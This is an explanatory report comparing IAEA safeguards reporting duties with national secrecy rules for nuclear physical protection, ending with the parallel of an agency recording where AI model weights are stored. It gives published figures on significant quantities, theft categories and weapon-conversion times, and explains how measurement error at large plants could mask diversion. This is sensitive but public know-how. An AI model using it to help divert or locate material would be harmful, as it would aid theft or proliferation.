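# IAEA Safeguards Declarations and the Secrecy of Nuclear Physical Protection, with Lessons for an Agency Holding AI Weight Locations

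## Two sets of rules for the same nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors need to know where a state keeps its nuclear material and how much there is. The people who guard the material against theft and sabotage want very few people to have this information. Governments therefore work under two sets of rules, safeguards and physical protection, which apply to the same uranium and plutonium but differ on who may know about it.

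### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article II of the IAEA's Statute, which entered into force in July 1957, requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives or supervises does not serve any military purpose. At first, safeguards applied only to the particular items named in an agreement, often a reactor or fuel that one state had supplied to another. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) traces how agreements covering all of a country's peaceful nuclear material followed this item-by-item system of the 1960s.

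The change resulted from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that meet this definition are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

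Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. The non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to make or acquire them. They also agree, in Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear ...", in plain terms their civilian uranium, plutonium and thorium. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

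Under Article III, states accept safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they keep their promises under the treaty. They give the IAEA information about their nuclear industry for that use only.

The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), one motive for these offers was other states' worry that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The five states can also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of their agreements. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, including these five, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

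The amounts of metal involved are quite small. A bomb-maker can most directly use plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with 20% or more of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a weapon could be made. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up about half a litre. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb, and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The top category in American security rules starts lower still, at 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU or 2 kg of plutonium, because the formula counts each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams.

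### Safeguards and the state that might cheat

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a state's declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use and that the state has left nothing undeclared. The adversary is the government that signed the agreement. Inspectors look for diversion, which the IAEA defines, for a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, as the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Material that has left peaceful use for an unknown purpose therefore counts as diversion even if inspectors find no weapons workshop.

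The agency tries to detect three things in such a state: the diversion of declared material, the secret production or processing of material at declared sites, and any undeclared nuclear material or activity elsewhere on the state's territory. It offers what it calls credible assurance rather than certainty, and it hopes that the risk of early detection will deter governments from attempting any of these.

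A state cannot give that assurance about itself, so somebody outside it has to know. In *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, Johnston and Maerli (2003) examine what changes when the adversary is a government. Inspectors install their seals and instruments in a building that belongs to the party they are checking. That party also controls the operator's fences, guards and staff, so Johnston and Maerli dismiss as fallacious the idea that security fences at Russian nuclear sites could help to monitor Russia. Employees who hide a violation may well be loyal citizens following orders. A government can also draw on intelligence officers, engineers and code-breakers. Johnston and Maerli estimate that its resources are a million to a billion times those of an individual or small group, a rough figure based only on numbers of people.

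The IAEA also leaves the primary accounting to states. Each state counts its nuclear material and reports the result, and inspectors check the reports against what they find. They would have little to check without the state's declarations.

This does not necessarily mean that the IAEA treats every government as a suspect. Rockwood and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, want the agency and its members to present their relationship as a partnership rather than a contest. Johnston and Maerli seem to agree in part, observing that too much hostility can cause a treaty to fail and that a host state may reasonably insist on understanding any device that inspectors bring into its plants. The two views seem compatible. Cooperation helps inspectors gain access, and most of the states they visit may have nothing to hide, but the method must still work in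 a state that is hiding something.

### Physical protection and the thief or saboteur

Physical protection covers the measures that a state and its operators take against theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. Responsibility for it "rests entirely" with the state, according to the IAEA's 2018 guide *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, which repeats the principle from earlier recommendations. The state writes the law, appoints a regulator and assesses the threat, and the company or institute that runs the site puts the protection in place. The IAEA helps and advises, but its guidance is not binding and the agency does not provide guards.

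The IAEA guide names two main risks. Somebody might steal material to build a nuclear explosive, or damage a facility so that it releases radiation. The culprit could be an outsider or a disloyal employee, and the authorities usually do not know in advance who it will be. That uncertainty is a large part of the case for secrecy, because each further copy of a document adds some risk when any recipient might be the thief or talk to one. The guide therefore lists protecting sensitive information, along with deterrence, among the ways to prevent an attack from starting.

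A protection system has to detect an intruder, delay them, and bring in a response force before they finish. The guide allows an operator to make up for weak barriers with a fast response. At such a site, a thief who learned the response time from a leak would know how long they had to complete the theft, and one who also knew which room held the plutonium would not lose time searching for it.

The secrecy applies even between a government and its own nuclear operators. A state can give an operator an assessment of the likely attackers and let it design a defence to match, or it can prescribe the fences, locks and patrols itself. According to the guide, one advantage of prescribing them is that the state does not have to send the operator its threat assessment.

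According to Johnston and Maerli, states usually classify details of the protection system, the dates and times of transports, and the quantity and quality of the material at a specific location for these reasons. States must also declare the last item to the IAEA.

Their essay is out of date on one point. They wrote in 2003 that no treaty covered the protection of nuclear material inside a country, since the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dealt only with material in transit. States amended the convention in 2005, and the amendment, which has since entered into force, includes the same four objectives that the 2018 guide sets out for material in use and storage: preventing theft, recovering missing material, preventing sabotage and limiting its effects. States kept responsibility for physical protection, and no international inspectorate took it over in the way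 that the IAEA runs safeguards.

Both systems operate in the same buildings and share some of the work. An operator that counts its material carefully will notice a theft and also produce accurate reports for the IAEA, and the guide makes the state responsible for ensuring that accounting and security requirements do not conflict. But neither system can replace the other. Physical protection is meant to prevent a technician from stealing plutonium without the government's knowledge, although the loss may later show up in the safeguards accounts. Safeguards are needed to detect the government itself taking the plutonium, because the facility's guards may help it do so.

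### Two meanings of "safeguards information"

The vocabulary is confusing because in the United States "safeguards" often means security. American regulations on physical protection, in the eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, refer to "safeguards systems" that protect against sabotage and prevent theft. American officials also speak of "security and safeguards", where, Johnston and Maerli explain, "security" means physical protection and "safeguards" means the control and accounting of material. They worried about the practical effects of this confusion because they had seen the IAEA adopt, with very minor changes, seals that American laboratories designed for domestic use. A seal that is good enough against a thief may not hold up against a state.

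The most misleading term is the legal one, "Safeguards Information". The eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions*, in Part 73 of the US nuclear regulations, defines it as unclassified details of the security plans, procedures and equipment a licensee uses to protect its material and plant, and the location of certain equipment vital to the plant's safety. Another eCFR provision lists examples, including lock combinations, guard training plans and lists of vital equipment. To see this information, a person needs a background check with fingerprints and a job that requires access.

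The IAEA's nearest term is "safeguards relevant information", which means any information that helps the agency judge a state's compliance. It comes from the state's declarations, the agency's own inspections and analysis, and other sources such as satellite images, trade records or tips from third parties.

The two terms are nearly opposite in meaning. A lock combination is Safeguards Information under the American definition but is of no use to an IAEA inspector. The plutonium inventory of a storage hall is central to the inspector's work, but the American definition mentions accounting only when it refers to detailed procedures that serve physical protection. That definition also has a catch-all clause for other facts whose release would make theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely, so the two categories can overlap. Here, *safeguards data* means what states declare to the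 IAEA and what its inspectors find, and *Safeguards Information*, with capitals, means the American category.

The American rules may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would revise the handling of Safeguards Information and much else in Part 73. The final rule had not been published as of 1 September 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date.

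### The state that might attack

Neither set of rules deals well with a foreign government that wants to destroy a nuclear site. Careful accounting will not expose its plans, because it has no need to take the material, and guards and fences will not stop its missiles. It wants to know where the buildings are, what goes on inside them and where the most valuable material is, and the declarations that states send to the IAEA contain a good deal of this information. It cares little about lock combinations or patrol times.

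The 2018 guide on physical protection covers only theft of material for use in a nuclear explosive and sabotage with radiological consequences. Bombing a reactor could have such consequences, but the guide's measures, such as barriers, response forces and checks on the trustworthiness of staff, are designed for intruders and disloyal employees. The guide mentions that a state may want to protect its facilities for other reasons, such as their economic importance or the electricity they supply, but offers no guidance on how to do so.

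The NPT is hardly more help. Its articles cover the transfer and acquisition of weapons, safeguards, peaceful use and disarmament, and none of them forbids an attack on a declared site. The closest passage is in the preamble, where the parties recall their duty under the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. The Charter already binds them to that duty, and the treaty adds no promise of its own. A state that feels threatened can withdraw under Article X on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

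An attacking state, unlike a thief, might get the information through the IAEA. It may be a member, and it may hold one of the 35 seats on the Board of Governors, which oversees safeguards and receives reports on individual states. A government that fears attack by such a state has an understandable reason to tell the agency less, but one that is secretly diverting material has a strong reason to claim the same fear. This problem is part of Iran's dispute with the agency over the whereabouts of its enriched uranium.

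The question is whether one agency can hold this information in enough detail to catch a cheating state without making theft or attack easier. The IAEA has had to answer it in practice for more than half a century. A future agency verifying an agreement on advanced AI would face the same question if it recorded where the most capable models are stored. It would need to track their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and because the original stays in place, a theft would leave no gap in the inventory.

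## What a state must tell the inspectors

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept safeguards by concluding comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Under it, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job, but that is still quite a lot. A state must describe each nuclear plant, report the weight of the nuclear material in it, and keep reporting as material moves.

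States with very little nuclear material can sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. States without one send the documents listed below. Some deadlines come from the model agreement and others from the standard Subsidiary Arrangements, in which each state and the agency settle the practical details. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) sets out both.

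| Document | What the IAEA learns | Precision | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design information | A plant's address, purpose and layout, and where material sits and moves inside it | Descriptions and drawings | Existing plants: within 60 days of the agreement's entry into force. New plants: first notice on the decision to build, then a full questionnaire 180 days before construction and another 180 days before material arrives |
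| Initial report | All material past the mining and ore-processing stage | Weights, by plant or by batch | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| Inventory change report | Each batch that enters, leaves or changes | Grams for plutonium and enriched uranium | Within 30 days of the end of the month of the change |
| Material balance report, with a physical inventory listing | Every batch present at a stocktaking | Grams, as above | Within 30 days of the stocktaking |
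| Notice of an international transfer | What will move, from where, to where and when | Expected quantities and approximate dates | Exports: normally two weeks before packing. Imports: by the day the state takes responsibility |
| Special report | A possible loss, or a breach that could allow one | Whatever the state knows | Within 72 hours |

### Design information and material balance areas

Design information is the description of a facility that a state gives the agency. It covers the facility's location, purpose and nominal capacity, and the layout of the main equipment that uses or processes nuclear material. It also covers the form, location and flow of the material, the features of the building that help contain it, and the operator's procedures for counting it. The state enters this information in a questionnaire, but can ask inspectors to read particularly sensitive parts on its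 premises.

This information reveals a good deal about where a new plant will keep its material, but not about its stock, since there may be none yet. Someone who read the questionnaire for a fuel plant would learn which part of the building receives the uranium, which equipment processes it and where the finished product waits for shipment.

The 1972 model required states to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", so a state could build most of a plant before telling anyone. In 1992 the Board of Governors changed this to require notice when a state decides to build. The first notice can be very short; the IAEA's example is "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each". The state provides more detail as the design develops. It must also report a modification as soon as it decides to make one, because the agency may have to move a camera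 or change its measurements. Inspectors can check the plant against the description at any time until the plant is decommissioned.

The agency then uses the design information to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are spaces where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and, when necessary, the contents. Each area may be a whole facility or part of one, and its size depends on how accurately the operator can measure. A state can request a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

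The requirements are simpler for a laboratory or factory that holds no more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. The state reports the user's name and address, the use of the material and the accounting procedures. The effective kilogram counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons grade. For plutonium, it equals an ordinary kilogram. For enriched uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is 400 kg of uranium at 5% enrichment and about 2.8 kg at 60%.

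The accounting reports identify the material balance area that holds each batch, and the design information shows where that area is and what it looks like. The operator keeps more detailed records at the plant. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a reactor's operating records show the location of each fuel element at any time. Inspectors can examine these records during a visit, but the model agreement does not require the state to copy them into its regular reports.

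### The accounting reports

The initial report is the opening balance from which the agency builds a single inventory of all the nuclear material under safeguards in the state, whatever its origin. The agency prefers a list of batches but accepts a summary for each facility. It advises states to submit the report even if they are unsure it is complete, because they can correct it later.

After that, the state reports changes batch by batch. A batch is a portion of material that one set of measurements can describe, such as a drum of powder or a group of identical fuel assemblies. For plutonium, the state gives the weight in grams. For enriched uranium, it gives the total weight of uranium and the combined weight of the fissile isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-233, both in grams. Dividing the second weight by the first gives the enrichment. The state need only report natural uranium, depleted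 uranium and thorium in kilograms.

A four-character code gives the material's physical form, chemical composition and type of container, and whether it has been in a reactor. BQ2F, for example, stands for complete fresh fuel elements containing dioxide. One line of a report can therefore show how many grams of uranium a given area holds, its enrichment, whether it is fuel or powder, and whether it is fresh or highly radioactive from use.

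The state reports the date and cause of each change in its stock of nuclear material. Material can arrive from abroad or from another area, or a reactor can produce it. It can leave as an export, a domestic shipment or measured waste. The category "other loss" covers accidents and theft. The state also attaches notes on the operator's plans, in particular when it will take stock of its material.

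The state also gives advance notice of international transfers. For an export of more than one effective kilogram, it gives the expected quantity and composition, the area the material will leave from, the place and date of packing, and approximate dates of dispatch and arrival. For an import, it gives the place of delivery and the date of unpacking. Inspectors can then measure and seal the shipment before it leaves, or watch it being unpacked. The model agreement does not require the state to give the route or details of the escort.

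### The material balance equation

At intervals, typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means counting and measuring what is actually in the area or a statistically valid sample of it. The state sends the agency a list of every batch and a calculation that compares the stock with the books. The formula is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period (PB), plus everything added (X), minus everything removed (Y), minus the physical inventory at the end (PE).

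A plant that makes plutonium fuel might start the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receive 800 kg and ship 790 kg, leaving 110 kg on its books. If the operator then measures 107 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the type of plant. In a reactor, the operator counts whole fuel assemblies, so the figure should be zero and anything else needs an explanation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so the IAEA expects a nonzero figure. It can be negative, meaning that the operator found more material than the books listed. For plutonium fuel fabrication, the expected uncertainty in closing a balance is 0.5% (one standard deviation). For 800 kg, that is 4 kg, so a gap of 3 kg could easily be measurement error.

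At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the expected uncertainty is 1%. On the same 800 kg, that is 8 kg, the amount the agency plans its inspections around. A government that took 8 kg over a year might hide the theft within normal measurement error. Accounting at large plants has this weakness even when everyone reports in grams. One response is to draw up balances more often, and at some plants the operator gives the agency inventory data almost as soon as it is collected.

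Vague figures would make the calculation worthless, because the result is a small difference between large numbers and any errors in those numbers carry into it. If the state at the fuel plant rounded all four figures to the nearest 50 kg for security reasons, each could be off by up to 25 kg and the result by up to 100 kg, enough plutonium for about a dozen weapons by the agency's planning figure. A declaration that a store holds "several hundred kilograms" would be even less useful.

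The enrichment has to be exact for a similar reason. An operator could replace 10 kg of uranium enriched to 60% with 10 kg enriched to 5%. The total weight of uranium would still balance, but the separate account for uranium-235 would be short by 5.5 kg, because the first lot contained 6 kg of the isotope and the second only 0.5 kg.

The agency also compares reports with each other. When one area ships a batch, another area or another country should report receiving it, and the two measurements should be close. If a state gave only ranges, this comparison would be nearly impossible, weakening the check on its trading partners as well as on itself.

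### Continuity of knowledge and special reports

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything at each visit, so between stocktakings they rely largely on seals and cameras. If they measure and seal a container of plutonium and later find the seal intact, they can normally accept the earlier measurement. This unbroken record of where verified material is, kept by seals, cameras and inspections, is called continuity of knowledge. Under the model agreement, routine inspections at larger facilities may be no more intensive than is "necessary and sufficient" to maintain it.

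This saves a lot of work at reactors. Some now run for 18 months between refuellings, so the core may be closed when the yearly check falls due. If the core has been under seal since the last check, inspectors wait until the next opening to verify the fuel inside. If the seal broke in the meantime, the state's figures would be just as detailed, but nobody outside the state could tell whether they still described the fuel in the core, and the agency would have to establish the inventory again.

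A special report covers events that upset this routine. A state must send one without delay if it believes that it has lost, or may have lost, more material than an agreed limit, or if the containment has unexpectedly changed so that somebody could remove material without permission. A hole in the wall of a store could be enough, even if nothing is missing. A significant delay to an international shipment also requires a special report.

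This declaration comes closest to a report on security. The state must tell an outside body within three days that a barrier around its nuclear material has failed, perhaps before it has repaired the barrier. The agency can then ask for more details, and the standard arrangements require the state to reply immediately.

### Significant quantities and the one-month goal

The agency plans around amounts it calls significant quantities and does not pursue every missing gram. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU). For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs more enrichment before it is useful in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

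Suppose a state declares 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or 10.6 significant quantities. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount inspectors are trying to detect. If the state were allowed a 10% error in its declaration, about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity, could go missing undetected.

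Time matters as much as weight. The IAEA estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or HEU, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months |

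These estimates assume that the state already has the necessary workshops and has tested its methods, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. They are one reason to protect the chemical form stated in a declaration, since it shows how much work would be left for whoever took the material.

The agency sets targets, called timeliness goals, for how often and how thoroughly it checks. For one significant quantity of HEU, the goal is to detect diversion within one month. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says the agency reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025, when its check of Iran's HEU was already overdue and Iran had stopped sending accounting reports.

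The agency cannot meet a one-month goal with written reports alone. If an operator moves a batch on 1 January, the state has until 30 days after the end of January to report it, so the agency may not hear of the move for about two months. By then a state with HEU metal could have made the weapon parts several times over. Inspectors must therefore visit between reports and compare the operator's current records with the material on site. At plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the model agreement allows routine inspections on 24 hours' notice, and the agency can make some visits without notice.

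### What the Additional Protocol adds

All of this works well for material that the state has declared, but much less well against a secret plant elsewhere in the country. In the early 1990s the agency had to recognize that some states with comprehensive agreements had undeclared material and activities. The main legal response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires a state that accepts it to describe its nuclear industry as a whole, including places that may contain no nuclear material. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text, INFCIRC/540, whose Article 2 lists the declarations.

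The most detailed item concerns sites. For each site, the state provides a map and a general description of every building, including its use and its contents if the use does not make them obvious. The site includes waste stores, hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive objects) and other installations that provide essential services to the plant. The agency wants the map to show the boundary, scale and orientation, with labels that match the list of buildings. The map should include every building inside the boundary regardless of who owns it, such as a private company's workshop.

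The state must also declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium ore to used fuel, even if no nuclear material is involved. This covers any work the government funds, authorises or controls, including work abroad. The duty is weaker for private research, which the state must make "every reasonable effort" to report only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste.

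The state also reports the location and scale of operations at factories that make specialised nuclear equipment, and it can give a year's output as the measure of scale. Every quarter, it reports exports of listed equipment and materials, including the quantity and where the buyer intends to use them. These reports give the agency information about the importing country, which the agency can ask to confirm the delivery. The state also declares uranium mines, large stocks of less refined uranium and thorium, and the government's nuclear plans for the next ten years.

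Most of these declarations are due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year. They are much less precise than the accounting reports. The protocol explicitly does not require detailed accounting for mines and stocks of unrefined material, and the agency accepts rounded figures and estimates for such stocks. The agency can work with less precision here because it uses the declarations to look for inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes far more centrifuge parts than the country's declared plants could use. The protocol forbids the agency to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

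A state gives exact weights of nuclear material in its accounting reports, but only for a limited number of plants. Under the Additional Protocol, it roughly describes many more places, including some that outsiders might not otherwise connect with its nuclear programme.

### What the model agreements leave out

Neither model text requires a state to report how many guards a site has, when they patrol, how the alarms work, how quickly help would arrive, who the government thinks is likely to attack, or the results of staff background checks. INFCIRC/153 does not mention physical protection. The Additional Protocol mentions it in the preamble, as something the agency must respect, and again as one of the grounds on which a state can request managed access, an inspection arranged so that inspectors do not see protected details. The questionnaires for individual plants are more detailed than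 the model texts, but the rule of minimum information applies to them too.

A similar limit applies to military uses that the NPT permits, such as fuel for submarine reactors. A state may take material out of safeguards for this purpose under an arrangement with the agency. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement must not involve classified knowledge of the military activity.

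The declarations overlap somewhat with security information. The containment features in the design information may include walls and doors that would also delay a thief. A guardhouse inside a declared site is a building, so the state would presumably have to mark it on the map and say what it is for, but not how many people are inside or what weapons they carry.

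## What nuclear security rules treat as sensitive

A few short treaty articles protect nuclear security information, but none lists what is secret. The IAEA's guidance is much more detailed but does not bind states. So a government that refuses to reveal how much plutonium it keeps in a particular hall usually relies on its own national law.

### The convention and its Article 6

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987. Its original text, found in *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019), focuses on international transport. Apart from a few express commitments, it does not affect a state's "sovereign rights" over the material it uses, stores or moves at home.

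The first paragraph of Article 6 requires each state to protect any information it receives in confidence from another party under the convention. If states give confidential information to an international organisation, steps must also be taken to protect it there. Under the second paragraph, the convention does not oblige a state to provide information that its national law forbids it to share, or that would jeopardise its own security or the physical protection of nuclear material.

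The 2005 Amendment, in force since 2016, made modest changes to both paragraphs. The duty of care now also covers confidential information given to states outside the convention, and a state that receives information in confidence needs the sender's consent before passing it on. The exemption now covers nuclear facilities as well as nuclear material, so a state can withhold details that would make a reactor easier to sabotage. The clauses on national law and state security stayed the same.

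The exemption looks broad. A state can bring information under it by passing a law against disclosure, and Article 6 does not specify who should check a claim that disclosure would be dangerous. Another article provides for disputes to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

However, the exemption in Article 6 applies only to information that the convention itself would otherwise require, which is very little. States must name a contact point, supply the laws implementing the convention and, after a theft, alert other states that appear to be concerned. They do not have to provide inventories or site plans. Under the amended text, the convention also does not affect a state's other obligations under international law, and a safeguards agreement creates such obligations. On a plain reading, Article 6 gives a state no right to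 leave a storage hall out of its reports to the IAEA.

### Principle L and the nuclear terrorism convention

The Amendment also added twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L. Under Principle L, on confidentiality, a state should set requirements for protecting information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise the protection of nuclear material or facilities. The principle is legally binding, but parties have to apply it only as far as is reasonable and practicable. Each state also decides which information qualifies.

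Article 7 of the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, also adopted in 2005, requires states to exchange information to prevent and investigate attacks, then repeats the two rules of the original Article 6 almost word for word. The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a draft guide discussed below, cites Principle L and Article 7 as the treaty provisions that recognise the need for confidentiality.

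### INFCIRC/225

The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, advise each state to specify which information needs protection and how strong that protection should be. Operators should give sensitive information only to people who have passed suitable background checks and need it for their work. They should guard information about weaknesses in the protection system especially closely. Before a shipment, only designated officials should know the date and route.

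Although these are recommendations, the IAEA describes them as guidance on meeting obligations under the convention, and some supplier states make the recommended levels of protection a condition of nuclear trade.

The IAEA is revising the document for the first time in more than a decade. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists information and computer security among the priorities. It also argues that nuclear security must take account of threats from states, though it concedes that these lie "outside the traditional IAEA purview". The new text may take some time, since WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport, reported in 2025 that the revision was at Step 5 of the IAEA's drafting process, with expert meetings still to come.

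### Material categories and the graded approach

It would be wasteful to guard every gram of uranium like a bomb. Under the graded approach, protection becomes stricter as the possible consequences of theft or sabotage become worse. For theft, the convention and INFCIRC/225 sort material into three categories:

| Material, not yet irradiated in a reactor | Category I | Category II | Category III |
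|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in enriched uranium below 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is in Category III regardless of quantity, because a thief would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb. After use, it normally moves up to Category II.

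The convention sets requirements for each category when an international shipment stops in storage. Category III material must be in an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the state must also check the trustworthiness of everyone who enters, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force. American regulations copy these levels, and CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 73* equates Category I with the American "formula quantity".

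Category I begins at 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, a fifth of the 25 kg significant quantity used in safeguards. Uranium enriched to 60% reaches this threshold at 8.3 kg. For plutonium, the Category I threshold is a quarter of plutonium's significant quantity, and some protection applies to any amount of plutonium over 15 g.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to plan their work, while a security officer uses the category to decide how well to guard one store. Five thefts of 5 kg would add up to a significant quantity, so it makes sense to prevent even one.

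Location details therefore become sensitive at amounts that would matter little in safeguards planning. A laboratory with 6 kg of uranium-235 in HEU holds about a quarter of a significant quantity, but it needs the highest level of protection and has good reason not to disclose which room holds the material.

The categories are of little help in judging the risk of sabotage. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, treats sabotage as a separate threat in its guide to categorisation and calls the theft of fissile material "by far the greatest concern". A saboteur might prefer used fuel to fresh plutonium because used fuel could spread far more radioactivity, and would look for the cooling systems rather than the vault.

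### What the IAEA guide counts as sensitive

The IAEA's *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) gives the most detailed advice on secrecy. It defines sensitive information as information whose "unauthorized disclosure, modification, alteration, destruction, or denial of use" could compromise nuclear security. Because this definition covers alteration as well as disclosure, a false inventory can be as much of a security problem as a leaked one.

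The guide recommends that states consider controls on at least these types of information:

- physical protection systems and guard forces
- the quantity and form of material in use, storage or transport, including accounting information
- important computer systems and sensitive technology
- contingency plans and threat assessments
- personal information about staff and contractors
- weaknesses in any of these areas, and historical information about them

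The list thus explicitly includes accounting information. The 2025 draft, meant to replace the guide, keeps it there. An annex to the draft also goes through individual examples, and the table below shows the most relevant ones.

| Subject | Typically sensitive | Typically not sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Quantity, type and form of material at a specified location | Throughput of a plant under IAEA safeguards; combined totals of radioactive waste |
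| Storage locations | Layout and construction of places that could hold material; the contents of a particular waste building | A general map of the site's position and boundary |
| Transport | Routes, times, escorts and security measures | Basic design of transport packages |
| Protection plans | Security plan, sensor positions, guards per shift, weapons, response plans | The existence of a guard force or contingency plan |
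| Accounting | The design information questionnaire; locations of material balance areas | General accounting principles; a site's yearly figure for material unaccounted for |

In most rows, the existence of something is public but its details are secret. Governments advertise their guard forces to reassure the public and deter attackers, but they do not disclose how many guards work the night shift. A site's address is rarely secret, since anyone can find it on an online map, but the building or room that holds the material and the amount stored there are sensitive.

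The IAEA marks some entries on the list of sensitive information for accuracy as well as secrecy. Inventories need protection from tampering because an insider who could alter the record of what is in a store might remove material without anyone noticing. Safety sometimes takes priority over secrecy. Transport rules can require a label on the outside of a package showing what is inside and how much, even though those facts are also on the list.

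None of these ratings is mandatory. Each state decides how to classify each item, and the annex advises states to consider whether the information is already public and whether harmless facts become sensitive when combined.

The guide offers a graded scale for documents, similar to the one for material. In its example, information is "secret" if an attacker could use it to cause grave damage at a facility, "confidential" if the damage would be serious, and "restricted" if it would be significant. The civil nuclear sector almost never uses "top secret".

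To apply the need-to-know principle, an organisation should keep a list of everyone with access to sensitive information and withdraw access when the need ends. The guide also recommends sending all requests for disclosure through a single office, because people seeking secrets often ask several departments and combine the answers.

International inspectors can meet the need-to-know test. Both versions of the guide recognise that states often have to share information with international organisations, and recommend an agreement guaranteeing that it will be protected in line with the supplying state's requirements. An inspector verifying a plutonium store needs to know what is in it, so the practical question is how well the agency will protect that information.

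### What the 2025 revision changes

The draft is dated September 2025. In 2026, GRS's *NST070*, a status page run by a German nuclear safety organisation, listed it at Step 12, the stage of final decisions and editing. The definition of sensitive information and the treatment of inventories and transport are essentially the same, and the main change is in emphasis.

The 2015 guide already covered accuracy and availability, but the new text gives them priority over confidentiality when losing them would do more harm. A reactor operator who receives a false temperature reading may be in more danger than one whose manual has leaked. In *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, StJohn-Green welcomes the change, arguing that the older guide treated information too much like physical material. Locking a document in a safe does little if someone has already copied it or can work out its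 contents from other sources.

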